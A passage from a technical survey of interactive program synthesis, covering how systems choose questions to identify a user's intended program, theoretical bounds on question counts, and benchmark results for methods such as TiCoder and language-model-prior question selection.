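| Information gain, no grouping | 11 | 184 | 5,082 | 3 |
| Information gain, rows grouped by output | 409 | 717 | 276 | 193 |

Without grouping, information gain solved no more tasks in four rounds than the baseline. Users no longer had to find errors themselves, but they had to answer thousands of questions about rows that were already correct. The large improvement came from limiting the rows the system considered, which also made it miss 190 more errors. This is probably a good trade-off for a spreadsheet user, though a missed error does more harm than an unneeded question, which the user can answer by confirming the result on the screen.

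### Learned and faster selection

A solver needs a formula for what each program does, and a spreadsheet tool needs a list of rows. Neither approach helps much when the input is, say, a map with walls and objects in any of 256 squares. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to produce the next input directly from the examples so far. During training, the network represents each program as a point in a space and each set of examples as a probability distribution over that space. Training raises the probability of the program that produced the examples and lowers the probability of other programs, which maximises an estimate of the information gain.

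They tested the query network on Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. A second network then wrote a program from five examples, and they counted the program as correct if it also passed 95 more. With one such program-writing network, 32.3% of the programs were correct when the examples were random, 48.5% when the query network chose them, and 47.6% when they were carefully constructed for the benchmark.

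On short list-processing programs, the result depended on when the search for a program stopped. If it continued until it found the exact program, accuracy was 81.6% with the learned questions, about the same as with the benchmark's examples (81.2%) and far above random ones (50.7%). If it stopped at the first program that fitted the five examples, accuracy was only 68.2% with the learned questions, compared with 80.3% with the benchmark's examples. Five informative examples can still leave several candidate programs, and unlike SampleSy, the network has no way to check whether any disagreement remains.

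LearnSy, introduced in 2023, reduces the computation needed for scoring. It estimates how often programs will agree on an input by treating the behaviour of each operation as a simple random event instead of calculating it exactly. On automated tasks, where no person has to answer, it reduced the running time of existing solvers by up to 43.0%.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, compared LearnSy with SampleSy on 80 tasks that transform tables and 15 that transform JSON, a format for nested data:

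| | Table tasks: rounds | Table tasks: seconds per round | JSON tasks: rounds | JSON tasks: seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampleSy | 5.1 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| LearnSy | 4.2 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

LearnSy was faster on both sets, but it needed more rounds on the JSON tasks. SampleSy found the intended program in 77.5% of tasks and LearnSy in 76.2%. Most of the failures occurred because both methods drew their questions from a fixed set of inputs, and the programs left at the end agreed on that set but differed on other inputs. Asking the questions in a different order would not have prevented these failures.

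### How hard the question is to answer

All these rules treat every question as equally hard for the user to answer. For the nine toy programs, (−1,1) and (−48213,90771) have the same score, so a solver may return either. A system could break such ties in favour of small numbers or short strings without asking any extra questions. The choice is harder when an informative input takes real work to label. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly address this mental effort.

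People seem to take a question's complexity into account when they ask one. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) modelled the questions that people asked to resolve an ambiguous situation in a game. The model had to include both how informative a question was and how complex it was to produce questions like theirs.

Barnaby and colleagues put both considerations into the selection rule of their 2026 tool, Socrates, which asks multiple-choice questions. It looks for the question Q with the highest value of

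(1 − max_i |H_i| / |H|) − λ · C(Q)

H is the set of remaining candidates, and H_i is the subset that would be left if the user picked option i. The part in brackets is the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would remove, so by itself it is equivalent to the minimax rule with equally likely programs. C(Q) measures the question's complexity, for instance by counting the conditions it mentions, and λ sets the weight given to complexity.

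In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. A picture of a crowd might distinguish the candidate programs well, but she would have to label every face in it. Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo of three people, who differ in hair colour, expression and position, and asks which of them should stay unblurred.

In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of Socrates' questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to label inputs chosen by SampleSy or SmartLabel. The questions also differed in form, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty for complexity. Simpler scenarios can also require more rounds. When Barnaby and colleagues used any scenario that separated two programs instead of searching for the best one, the scenarios became about a third simpler, but the number of rounds doubled, from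 4.4 to about 9.

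## How many questions does it take to identify the program?

The number of questions depends less on how many candidate programs there are than on how evenly the inputs split them. Consider two families of 1,000 programs each, where every program takes a whole number x and returns true or false. Programs in the first family test whether x is greater than k, and programs in the second test whether x equals k, with k running from 0 to 999 in each family.

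For the first family, the system can begin by asking about the input 500. Half the programs return true for it and half return false, so either answer leaves 500 candidates. Further questions of the same kind leave at most 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ten questions are always enough.

In the second family, only the program with k = 500 returns true for 500. If the user answers false, 999 candidates remain, and no other input splits them better. In the worst case, the user answers false 998 times, and the system needs a 999th question to separate the last two programs. If every program is equally likely to be the target, the system needs about 500 questions on average.

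### A limit from counting answers

No method can guarantee fewer than ten questions for either family. Each answer is true or false, so nine questions allow at most 2⁹ = 512 different sequences of answers. With 1,000 programs, at least two would produce the same sequence, and the system couldn't tell them apart. In general, if each question has at most r possible answers, q questions can identify every one of n programs with different behaviour only if

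r^q ≥ n, or equivalently q ≥ log n / log r

The expected number of questions has a similar lower bound: the entropy of the prior divided by log₂ r. For 1,000 equally likely programs and true-or-false answers, the bound is 9.97 questions. With Xiong's uneven prior, which gives "x > 0" about half the probability, the bound falls to about 6.

The minimum number of questions is lower when answers have more possible values. In a third family of 1,000 programs, each returns x + k for a different k. If the user is asked what the program should return for 0, the answer is k, so one question identifies the target. A string answer can also take a great many values, which helps explain how SampleSy could average 3.5 questions on string tasks. With only yes-or-no answers, 10^50 programs that all behaved differently would need at least 167 questions.

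The counting limit is the same for the first two families, but the "equal to" programs need about a hundred times as many questions as the "greater than" programs because each answer gives less information on average. The best first question gives 1 bit of information about the "greater than" programs and only 0.011 bits about the "equal to" programs. Doubling the number of programs adds one question for the "greater than" family and 1,000 for the "equal to" family.

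Any two of the "equal to" programs also disagree on only two values of x. If every value is equally likely, a system that picked one of these programs without asking would be wrong at most 0.2% of the time. That may be good enough for some users, but someone who wants to flag a single customer number cares about exactly the inputs on which these programs differ.

Other families are difficult only for a few targets. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta considered a circle of m points and rules that each accept one unbroken stretch of it, like opening hours on a clock. A stretch of one point is as hard to find as the right k in "x equals k". A long stretch is easy to find, because the system can ask about widely spaced points until one falls inside and then find the two ends by halving. With 1,000 points and a stretch of 250, Dasgupta's formula gives at most about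 24 questions. If all stretches are equally likely, the average number of questions grows only with the logarithm of m.

Even the average number of questions can be large. Dasgupta's result implies that if the target program may accept any two of 1,000 numbers, every method needs at least 125 questions on average.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A complete questioning plan is a tree. It starts with one question, has a branch for each answer, and continues with another question on each branch until a single program is left. Finding the tree that needs the fewest questions, on average or in the worst case, is the *optimal decision tree* problem. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) showed that this problem belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

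*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) proves a similar result for program synthesis by comparing it with set cover, another hard problem. To identify the target program with certainty, the system must rule out every other program. Each input rules out a set of programs, and the goal is to find the fewest inputs whose sets together cover every program except the target.

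In the lowest-bit example from earlier, the inputs 2 and 3 each rule out one of the two wrong candidates and 6 rules out both, so the smallest cover is the single input 6. Finding the smallest cover is easy with two wrong programs but can be intractable with thousands of programs and inputs. Jha and Seshia show that any set cover problem can be written in this form, so an efficient way to ask the fewest questions would also solve set cover efficiently.

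### How far greedy rules can fall behind

The minimax rule and information gain are both *greedy* rules, since neither plans ahead. Dasgupta analysed the version for questions with two answers, which picks the most even split, and proved that its expected number of questions is at most

4 · Q* · ln(1/p_min)

Q* is the expected number of questions under the best possible plan, and p_min is the prior probability of the least likely program. For 1,000 equally likely programs, 4 ln 1,000 is about 28, so the greedy rule needs on average at most about 28 times as many questions as the best plan.

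This guarantee is much too loose for the "greater than" programs, because halving is the best plan for them. It is useful for families where nobody knows the best plan. If a family of 1,000 equally likely programs has a plan that averages ten questions, the greedy rule can't average 500 questions.

A greedy rule does badly when a question that removes few programs would make later questions much better. Suppose the candidates fall into several groups, and each group has its own inputs that repeatedly split it in half. The best plan first identifies the group that contains the target. The greedy rule may instead select questions that remove more programs at once but leave some in every group, so the halving starts later.

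The prior also matters. Dasgupta describes families of 2n + 1 programs in which some programs are extremely improbable. The best plan averages fewer than three questions, while the greedy rule averages at least n/2, or at least 50 for 201 programs.

When all programs are equally likely, the gap is smaller. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, proved that the greedy rule is then within a factor on the order of log n / log log n of the best plan. Researchers had already found cases where the greedy rule does this badly, so its guarantee can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

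Recent work has mainly simplified the proofs and covered more general cases. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) gives a method that allows any prior, any number of answers and a different cost for each question. Its expected cost is at most 8 ln n times the lowest possible. A system could use these costs to account for the user's effort.

*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives a method that chooses questions in groups. It looks for a group that takes little effort to answer and splits the candidates into small enough pieces. It asks those questions until the user's answers leave one piece, then repeats the process on the programs in that piece. For n candidate programs, the total effort is below 3.65 log₂ n times the best plan's in the worst case and 7.3 log₂ n times on average.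 For 1,000 programs, those factors are about 36 and 73. In most versions of the problem, guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than log n is NP-hard. These factors describe the worst possible family, so a greedy rule may come much closer to the best plan on an ordinary task.

### What a helpful teacher would need

A teacher who already knows the target can often identify it to a learner with very few examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the *teaching dimension* of a family as the number of examples such a teacher needs for the hardest target in it.

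For the "greater than" programs, the teaching dimension is two. If the target is "x > 500", the teacher shows that 500 gives false and 501 gives true. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning such a program. The expected error shrinks roughly as 1/n with n randomly chosen examples and roughly as 1/2ⁿ with n well-chosen questions, while two examples are enough if a teacher picks them.

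For the "equal to" programs, the teaching dimension is one, because showing that 500 gives true rules out the other 999. A system that starts by asking may need 999 questions to learn what the user could have shown it with one example. For families like this, it makes sense to let the user give an example before the system asks anything.

Adding one program to the family can raise the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,000. Suppose the added program always returns false. If it is the target, even a perfect teacher has to show all 1,000 values of k, because omitting any one would leave "x equals k" for that value as a candidate. No family of 1,001 programs can have a higher teaching dimension.

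Jha and Seshia use the teaching dimension as a lower limit on the number of examples a synthesis system needs for the hardest target. A teacher could have given any set of examples that identifies the target, so a system that asks questions can't need fewer examples than the best teacher would give. Their theory covers distinguishing inputs as well as systems that propose a program and receive an input on which it fails. The limit can be far too low. For the "equal to" programs, it is 1, but a system may need 999 examples. The teaching dimension is also hard to calculate for realistic languages, and Jha and Seshia note that nobody knows it even for simple programs with loops and linear arithmetic on whole numbers.

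A finite number of questions can be enough to identify a program even when the family is infinite. If k can be any whole number from 0 up, a system can find "x > k" by asking about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the user answers true, and then repeatedly halving the gap. For k = 1,000, that takes 20 questions. The number of questions has no upper limit across all k, but the process always ends. If the family instead contains infinitely many "x = k" programs and one program that always returns false, the process never ends when the target is the program that always returns false.

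For infinite families, Jha and Seshia also studied whether it matters which failing input an oracle returns. If the system can remember every example, always returning the smallest failing input doesn't make any more families learnable than returning an arbitrary one. Fewer families are learnable if the oracle returns only failing inputs smaller than some number the target is already known to accept. For example, if the target is "x is at most 10" and the system proposes "x is at most 20", the proposal fails only on 11 to 20. Those numbers are larger than any the target accepts, so this oracle can't return one to show that the proposal is wrong.

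### Learning to print data: from cubic to linear

In some families of programs, the system can work out most of the answers itself. *Proactive Synthesis of Recursive Tree-to-String Functions from Examples* (Mayer, Hamza and Kunčak, 2017) studies functions that turn structured data into text, such as one that prints Person("Joe", 31) as "Joe is 31 years old". The function prints every part of a record once, in order, and each kind of record has fixed text that goes before, between and after its parts. To learn the function, the system has to find this fixed text.

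Mayer and colleagues first construct a *test set*, a collection of inputs such that any two of these functions that agree on the whole collection agree on every input. The test set can grow with the cube of the size of the data definition, and they prove that some definitions have no smaller one. Without interaction, the user would have to supply the output for every input in the test set.

Their interactive method goes through the same test set, but uses the earlier answers to work out which outputs are still possible for each new input. If only one output is possible, the system fills it in; otherwise, it asks.

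Suppose a record prints as its one part with an unknown piece of text on each side. If the part prints as "a" and the user says the whole record prints as "aaa", the other two letters could both come before the part, both come after it, or one could be on each side. If the user then says the same kind of record prints as "aba" when its part prints as "b", each unknown piece must be "a". The system can now work out the output for any other part.

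Some pairs of answers are less informative, but Mayer and colleagues prove that among any four inputs that differ in only one part, the system can infer at least one output from the answers to the others. This limits the number of questions to |Q| + 3|D|, where |Q| is the number of data types and |D| is the number of kinds of record plus the total number of their parts. The limit grows linearly with the size of the definition.

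They tested this on data with three levels, where each first-level record contains a second-level record, which in turn contains a third-level one:

| Kinds of record at each level | Inputs in the test set | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 84 | 17 |
| 8 | 584 | 32 |
| 16 | 4,368 | 63 |

In the largest case, the system asked only about a quarter of the 243 questions the formula allows. The number of questions also depends on the function the user has in mind. For one way of representing binary numbers, the test set had 15 inputs, and the system asked three to six questions depending on how the user wanted the numbers printed.

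Many of the questions were also easier to answer than writing an output from scratch. In a task about printing a grammar, the system asked 14 questions for a test set of 116 inputs. Six of the questions showed part of the output, and two offered a list to choose from. For example, once the user had said that an empty symbol prints as "N", the system narrowed the output for the symbol containing "b" to "Nb" or "bN", and the user only had to pick one.

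These results depend on the narrow form of the functions. The proof doesn't apply to a function that prints one part twice or prints the parts in a different order.

### A bound for Python programs

Python programs have no such structure. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) still prove a limit on the number of questions by relaxing what it means for two programs to be the same and using a language model as the prior.

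The system first draws a sample S of N inputs from a distribution meant to resemble the inputs the program will receive. It treats two programs as equivalent if they return the same output for every input in S, which it can check by running them. It then tries to find the class of equivalent programs that contains the target.

The prior probability of a program is the probability that the language model writes it when shown the initial examples. A class's prior is the total for all the programs in it. The system then repeats these steps:

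1. It chooses the input in S with the highest information gain.
2. The oracle gives the correct output for that input.
3. The system removes the classes that return anything else and scales up the probabilities of the rest.
4. If one class now has more than half the total probability, the system stops and returns a program from it.

The limit on the number of questions depends on how predictable the answers are. If the most probable answer to a question has probability P, any answer gives at least −log₂ P bits of information. Chan and Cotterell assume that this minimum is at least γ bits for every question, so no answer has a probability above 2^(−γ).

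After each correct answer, the system divides the probability of every remaining class by the probability of that answer. The target's class always remains, so its probability grows by a factor of at least 2^γ each time. If it starts at p, then after t questions it is at least p · 2^(γt). The system must stop by the time this exceeds one half, so the number of questions T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

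The half brackets mean rounding down, and p must be at most one half to begin with. If p is 1/1,024, then 1/(2p) is 512, whose base-2 logarithm is 9. The limit is then:

| Guaranteed bits per answer (γ) | Highest probability of any answer | Most questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 91 |

The total number of programs doesn't appear in the formula. If the language model considers the target program half as likely, identifying it takes one more question when every answer gives 1 bit of information, and ten more when every answer gives only 0.1 bits.

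The formula's limit can be much too high when γ is very small. With the "equal to" programs, the answer false to the first question has a probability of 0.999, so γ is about 0.0014 bits. The formula then gives a limit of more than 6,000 questions, although 999 are always enough. The limit is too high because γ is set by the first question, which is the least informative, and later questions are more informative as fewer programs remain.

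The proof works for any way of choosing questions from S, as long as the questions meet the condition on γ. Choosing by information gain helps by finding questions with less predictable answers. Chan and Cotterell also prove that, under this rule, the expected number of questions is at most the entropy of the prior over classes divided by γ, if the target is drawn at random from the prior and every round offers some question that guarantees at least γ bits.

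### Comparison with random examples

A system that doesn't choose its questions could test a program on random inputs for which the user has supplied the correct outputs. A program that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs passes m such tests with probability at most 0.99^m, which falls below 5% at m = 299. The user would therefore have to label about 300 inputs to be 95% confident that the program's error rate is below 1%.

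That figure applies to one program chosen before the test. A system that picks from many candidates needs more inputs, because a bad program is more likely to pass by luck when there are many of them. Chan and Cotterell show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the target on all N inputs in S has an error of at most

(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

For a program with a prior probability of 1/1,024, reaching an error of 1% with 95% confidence takes 993 inputs. If the system chose them at random and asked about each one, the user would have to label all 993. Chan and Cotterell's method still compares programs on 993 inputs, but the user labels at most 10 of them if each answer gives at least 1 bit of information, or at most 91 if each gives 0.1 bits.

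A larger sample lowers the possible error but also divides the programs into more classes. The target's class may then start with a lower probability and take more questions to find. Chan and Cotterell used 64 inputs in their main experiments. With a prior of 1/1,024 and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 16%.

### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark whose hidden functions come from 1,114 Python tasks with solutions of 2 to 74 lines. They compared the method with the benchmark's own agent, a language model that decides which inputs to try and when to stop. Unlike Chan and Cotterell's system, the agent could also submit a program for checking up to twice and receive an input on which the program failed.

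Both started with either one or ten examples and could see at most 30 in total. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the agent and the second is for Chan and Cotterell's method:

| Model | Correct, starting with 1 | Examples seen, starting with 1 | Correct, starting with 10 | Examples seen, starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% → 16.6% | 19.0 → 15.8 | 12.5% → 17.6% | 27.6 → 25.1 |
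| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% → 21.2% | 16.6 → 12.9 | 14.2% → 27.3% | 26.9 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% → 22.9% | 19.5 → 9.0 | 15.6% → 32.2% | 27.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% → 33.4% | 11.1 → 10.8 | 29.9% → 41.5% | 18.8 → 19.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% → 24.0% | 13.3 → 5.9 | 11.3% → 33.2% | 21.4 → 19.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% → 17.0% | 16.2 → 13.5 | 26.4% → 22.6% | 22.9 → 23.7 |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B starting with ten examples. The largest reduction in examples used was 10.5, for Qwen2.5-7B starting with one. Ministral-8B was less accurate with the new method in both settings. All six models are fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the accuracies.

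The new method had a slight advantage in the results that start with one example, because Chan and Cotterell used all ten of the benchmark's examples to generate the sample S. When they generated S from the single visible example, accuracy changed by at most 2 points for five of the models. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 28.0%, still above the agent's 24.8%.

To measure how much the questions contributed, Chan and Cotterell also tested each model without them. They had the model write 112 programs, about as many as their question-asking method uses, and returned one from the largest group that fitted the initial example. Asking questions raised accuracy from 22.4% to 34.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 16.0% to 24.3% for Olmo3-7B, but only from 15.9% to 16.9% for Llama3.2-3B.

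The choice of question mattered much less. Questions chosen by information gain guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for randomly chosen ones. This saved at most about one example per run and had little effect on accuracy. Most runs were too short for better questions to save more. Runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one they started with. The averages in the table are higher mainly because they include runs in which none of the model's programs fitted the answers.

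### When a wrong program wins

The limit on the number of questions guarantees that the system will stop, but the program it returns may be wrong. Chan and Cotterell prove that this happens exactly when some wrong class has a higher prior probability than the target's class and fits every answer the user has given. The stopping rule makes this more likely because it requires only a bare majority. Suppose seven of ten sampled programs for finding shared elements remove duplicates and the other three keep them. If the seven agree on every input in S, they have 70% of the probability, so the system returns one of them without asking whether the user wanted to keep duplicates.

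If the language model's probabilities were accurate, the system would return the right class more than half the time when it stopped with a majority. Of the runs that started with one example, 34% to 63% ended with a majority for a wrong program, depending on the model. Only 28% to 48% of the runs that ended with a majority returned a correct program. Some of the wrong programs matched the target on all 64 inputs in S but failed on others, which the benchmark's test detected because it searches for any input that exposes a mistake. But Chan and Cotterell also found that, for every model, the class with the highest prior was the target's class much less often than its probability implied.

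Requiring a larger majority would guard against some of these errors but take more questions. It wouldn't help when the model never writes the right program. In 13% to 49% of runs, none of the sampled programs fitted all the answers. Sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs, four times the number in the main experiments.

Chan and Cotterell's limit also assumes that every answer is correct, as does Jha and Seshia's theory. If the user gives a wrong answer, the system may still stop within the expected number of questions, but any program it returns will reproduce the mistake.

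## How do language models use tests to clarify what the user wants?

A language model can write the questions as well as the candidate programs. Lahiri and colleagues introduced one such system, TiCoder, in 2022, and Fakhoury and colleagues developed it further in 2024. In TiCoder, the model writes tests that each pair an input with a proposed output. The user says which tests are right and keeps those along with the code.

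### How TiCoder works

The user supplies a description in ordinary language and the first line of a function, which gives its name and parameters. TiCoder then goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes a set of programs and a set of tests. In the 2024 experiments, it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each task.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
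3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs and shows the user the top one.
4. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". In the output version, a user who answers "fail" also gives the correct output.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
7. It returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs. Programs that pass more of the model's tests rank higher.

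TiCoder gets the tests by showing the model the function's first line, a placeholder for the code, and the start of a test to complete. Conventional test generators analyse a finished function, which doesn't exist yet at this point. Lahiri and colleagues also tried replacing the placeholder with one of the sampled programs.

For a test t, let G⁺ be the remaining programs that pass it and G⁻ those that fail it. The test's score is

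score(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

A test scores 1 if it splits the programs evenly and 0 if they all agree. Programs that crash on a test count in neither group, so a test that crashes 98 of 100 programs can still score 1 if one of the other two passes and the other fails. If no program crashes, ranking pass/fail questions by this score gives the same order as the minimax rule with equally likely programs.

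### Three programs and three tests

Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate the score with the request for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The user wants exactly two sequences and nothing else in the string. The model has written three programs and three tests, each of which proposes that some string should return true. The strings in this table are simple ones that produce the same pattern of passes and failures:

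| Candidate program | "Aa_bb" is true | "aa_bb_cc" is true | "aa_bb" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows a capital first letter and extra sequences | pass | pass | pass |
| Allows extra sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Allows exactly two lowercase sequences | fail | fail | pass |
| Score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before the user answers anything, the correct program ranks last because it passes only one of the model's three tests, and the other two tests are wrong. The first program, which is the most permissive, passes all three and ranks top.

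The first two tests have the same score, but one is more useful to this user. If TiCoder shows the user "aa_bb_cc", the user answers "fail" and TiCoder removes both wrong programs. If it shows "Aa_bb", the same answer removes only the first program, so TiCoder needs a second question. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't account for which answer is more likely.

The third test can't help choose between the programs. TiCoder may still show it after the others, because a user who approves it gets a confirmed example to keep with the code. Developers can rerun such tests after later changes to check that the function still behaves as they wanted.

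### What each answer removes

The pass/fail and output versions differ when the user answers "fail". Suppose ten programs look for the shared elements of [1,1,2] and [1,1,3]. Four return [1,1], three return [1], and three return [1,1,1,1] because they add an element for every matching pair. The model proposes [1,1] as the expected output, but the user wants [1]. A "fail" leaves six programs in the pass/fail version, but only three in the output version, because the user also types the correct output, [1].

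Both versions rank tests with the same score, which treats the failing programs as one group. In the output version, the score can undervalue a test on which the failing programs return many different outputs, since the user's correction would separate them. For a function that returns only true or false, the two versions are equivalent, because rejecting one value means the other is correct.

Lahiri and colleagues intend the answer "undefined" for inputs outside the function's range, tests with a syntax error, and tests whose result changes from one run to the next, such as a test that today is Sunday. TiCoder removes no programs after this answer, because the answer gives no information about which ones are right.

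### The benchmark simulation

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with seven language models on MBPP and HumanEval. A hidden reference program played the user. It approved a test if it returned the proposed output itself, and an input that crashed it counted as undefined. The table shows how often the top-ranked program passed all the benchmark's hidden tests. The last column shows how often at least one of the 100 sampled programs did:

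| Model and benchmark | No questions | Pass/fail, 1 answer | Pass/fail, 5 answers | Output, 1 answer | Output, 5 answers | Any of 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, MBPP | 69.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo, HumanEval | 62.6% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 89.6% |
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 48.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| CodeGen-6B, MBPP | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

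For GPT-4-turbo, the first answer brought most of the improvement. In the pass/fail version on MBPP, it added 10.9 points, and the next four answers together added 2.4. By then, TiCoder had few correct programs left to find among the original 100. With CodeGen-6B, a small open model, the later answers added more than the first. Correcting outputs also helped CodeGen-6B more, probably because it proposed wrong outputs more often. After five answers, its output version was 12.9 points ahead of its pass/fail version, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4-turbo.

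Fakhoury and colleagues report an average improvement of about 46 percentage points in the output version after five answers, but the 14 improvements in their table range from 16 to 54 points and average 33.5.

Some of the improvement may come from ranking the programs by the model's own tests, which doesn't require a user. The "no questions" column gives the accuracy of a single program drawn at random, while TiCoder returns the top program from a ranked list of 100, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the user's answers.

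Real users would also do worse than the reference program, which answers every question instantly and never makes a mistake. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that few people could say what a function should return for the 100th prime number. They describe the results as an upper bound. Some of the 15 people in their user study gave wrong answers.

The simulation is now mainly of historical interest because all seven models are obsolete. An earlier result, from 2022, is more informative about the tests themselves. Using OpenAI's Codex, TiCoder found a test the user would approve for 87% of MBPP tasks, after an average of 1.7 questions, and for 96% of HumanEval tasks, after an average of 1.5.

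### Why the code has to run against the tests

A simpler design would add the approved tests to the request and let the model write the code again. Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k, using tests supplied with the benchmarks:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| One test in the prompt | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| All supplied tests in the prompt | 80.9% | 70.4% |
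| TiCoder after one pass/fail answer | 81.6% | 76.1% |

Supplying the model with tests helped, but it didn't always write code that passed them. Answering one question from TiCoder worked slightly better on MBPP than supplying all the tests, and clearly better on HumanEval, because TiCoder ran the programs and discarded those that failed.

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They wrote 20 kinds of ambiguous request, each of which fit two different rules. For example, a function that removes duplicates might keep the numbers in their original order or sort them. They gave each model the same request and the same three inputs twice, once with outputs that followed the first rule and once with outputs that followed the second. A model succeeded only if both of its programs followed the right rule on new inputs.

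Of five open models, Qwen3.8-27B did this most often, in 65.8% of cases. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 60.6%, Qwen3.5-9B in 24.2%, and two older models in 11.1% each. The two 27B models could implement every rule, since they succeeded whenever a sentence stated it. When the rule appeared only in the tests, they often kept to their default reading. Qwen3.8-27B followed the first rule, usually its default, in 95.6% of cases and the second in 70.3%. Liang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so a model that works through the examples before writing code might do better.

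They also checked whether tests that are good at catching errors make better examples for the model. On 180 tasks, they compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of a collection of faulty programs with sets that caught 62%. Putting the stronger sets in the prompt changed accuracy by −0.6 to +1.1 points, all within the margin of error. A discriminating test is therefore worth choosing mostly because it removes wrong programs when a system runs it. An ordinary test may be about as useful as an example for the model.

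Correct examples still helped when requests left details unspecified. On a stricter version of MBPP, where most descriptions are one sentence long, they raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 70.9% to 79.5%. They made no clear difference on recent competition problems, which come with full statements.

### Why ask a person?

If a model can write the test, it might seem able to decide whether the test is right. Small models are poor at this, according to Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, an audit from August 2026. They gave two models competition problems and asked for complete tests with expected outputs. To check an output, they ran several programs that the competition sites had accepted as correct, and counted only inputs on which all of those programs agreed. The models' outputs matched this often:

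| Model | 142 development problems | 114 external problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, lightly fine-tuned | 44.2% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.9% | 50.1% |

The models wrote up to three tests at a time. On the external problems, every test in the set was correct only 2.5% of the time for the first model and 5.1% for the second.

Many of the inputs were also invalid, meaning that they broke the rules of the problem, for instance by going outside the permitted range. Later in the audit, two doctoral students reviewed 300 inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed or failed. From their judgments, Liang and colleagues estimate that 94% of such inputs were invalid. Most of the sample was made by mechanically changing earlier inputs. Among 50 inputs from a method that relied only on the model's own tests, the estimate was 66%.

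Two programs can behave identically on every permitted input and still differ on one that the problem rules out, so a search for distinguishing inputs will tend to find these invalid inputs. A person asked about one can answer "undefined". In a simulation, the reference program that stands in for the user gives that answer only if it crashes. Otherwise it returns an arbitrary output, which the system treats as what the user wants.

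Larger models predict outputs much better, although the available figures come from related tasks. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote valid test cases for formal specifications 96% of the time (247 of 258), while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 both exceeded 75%. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), GPT-4o correctly predicted a program's output for 97% of ordinary inputs on one benchmark and 98% on another. All four models in that study failed about twice as often on edge cases, where candidate programs are most likely to differ. The models could also read the program, whereas a system with several conflicting programs has to work out the correct output from the user's description.

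Models released since then are even stronger, but *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, still lists the correctness of expected outputs as an open challenge. One way to make the task easier is to have the model judge a given output instead of producing one. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) describes a system that runs the code on an input and asks a model for a pass/fail judgment on whether the result fits the description.

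Better prediction would remove calculation mistakes, but it wouldn't settle what an ambiguous request means. Similarly, *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) concludes mathematically that when models revise their code after seeing test results, ambiguity in the task leaves an error that better feedback can't remove.

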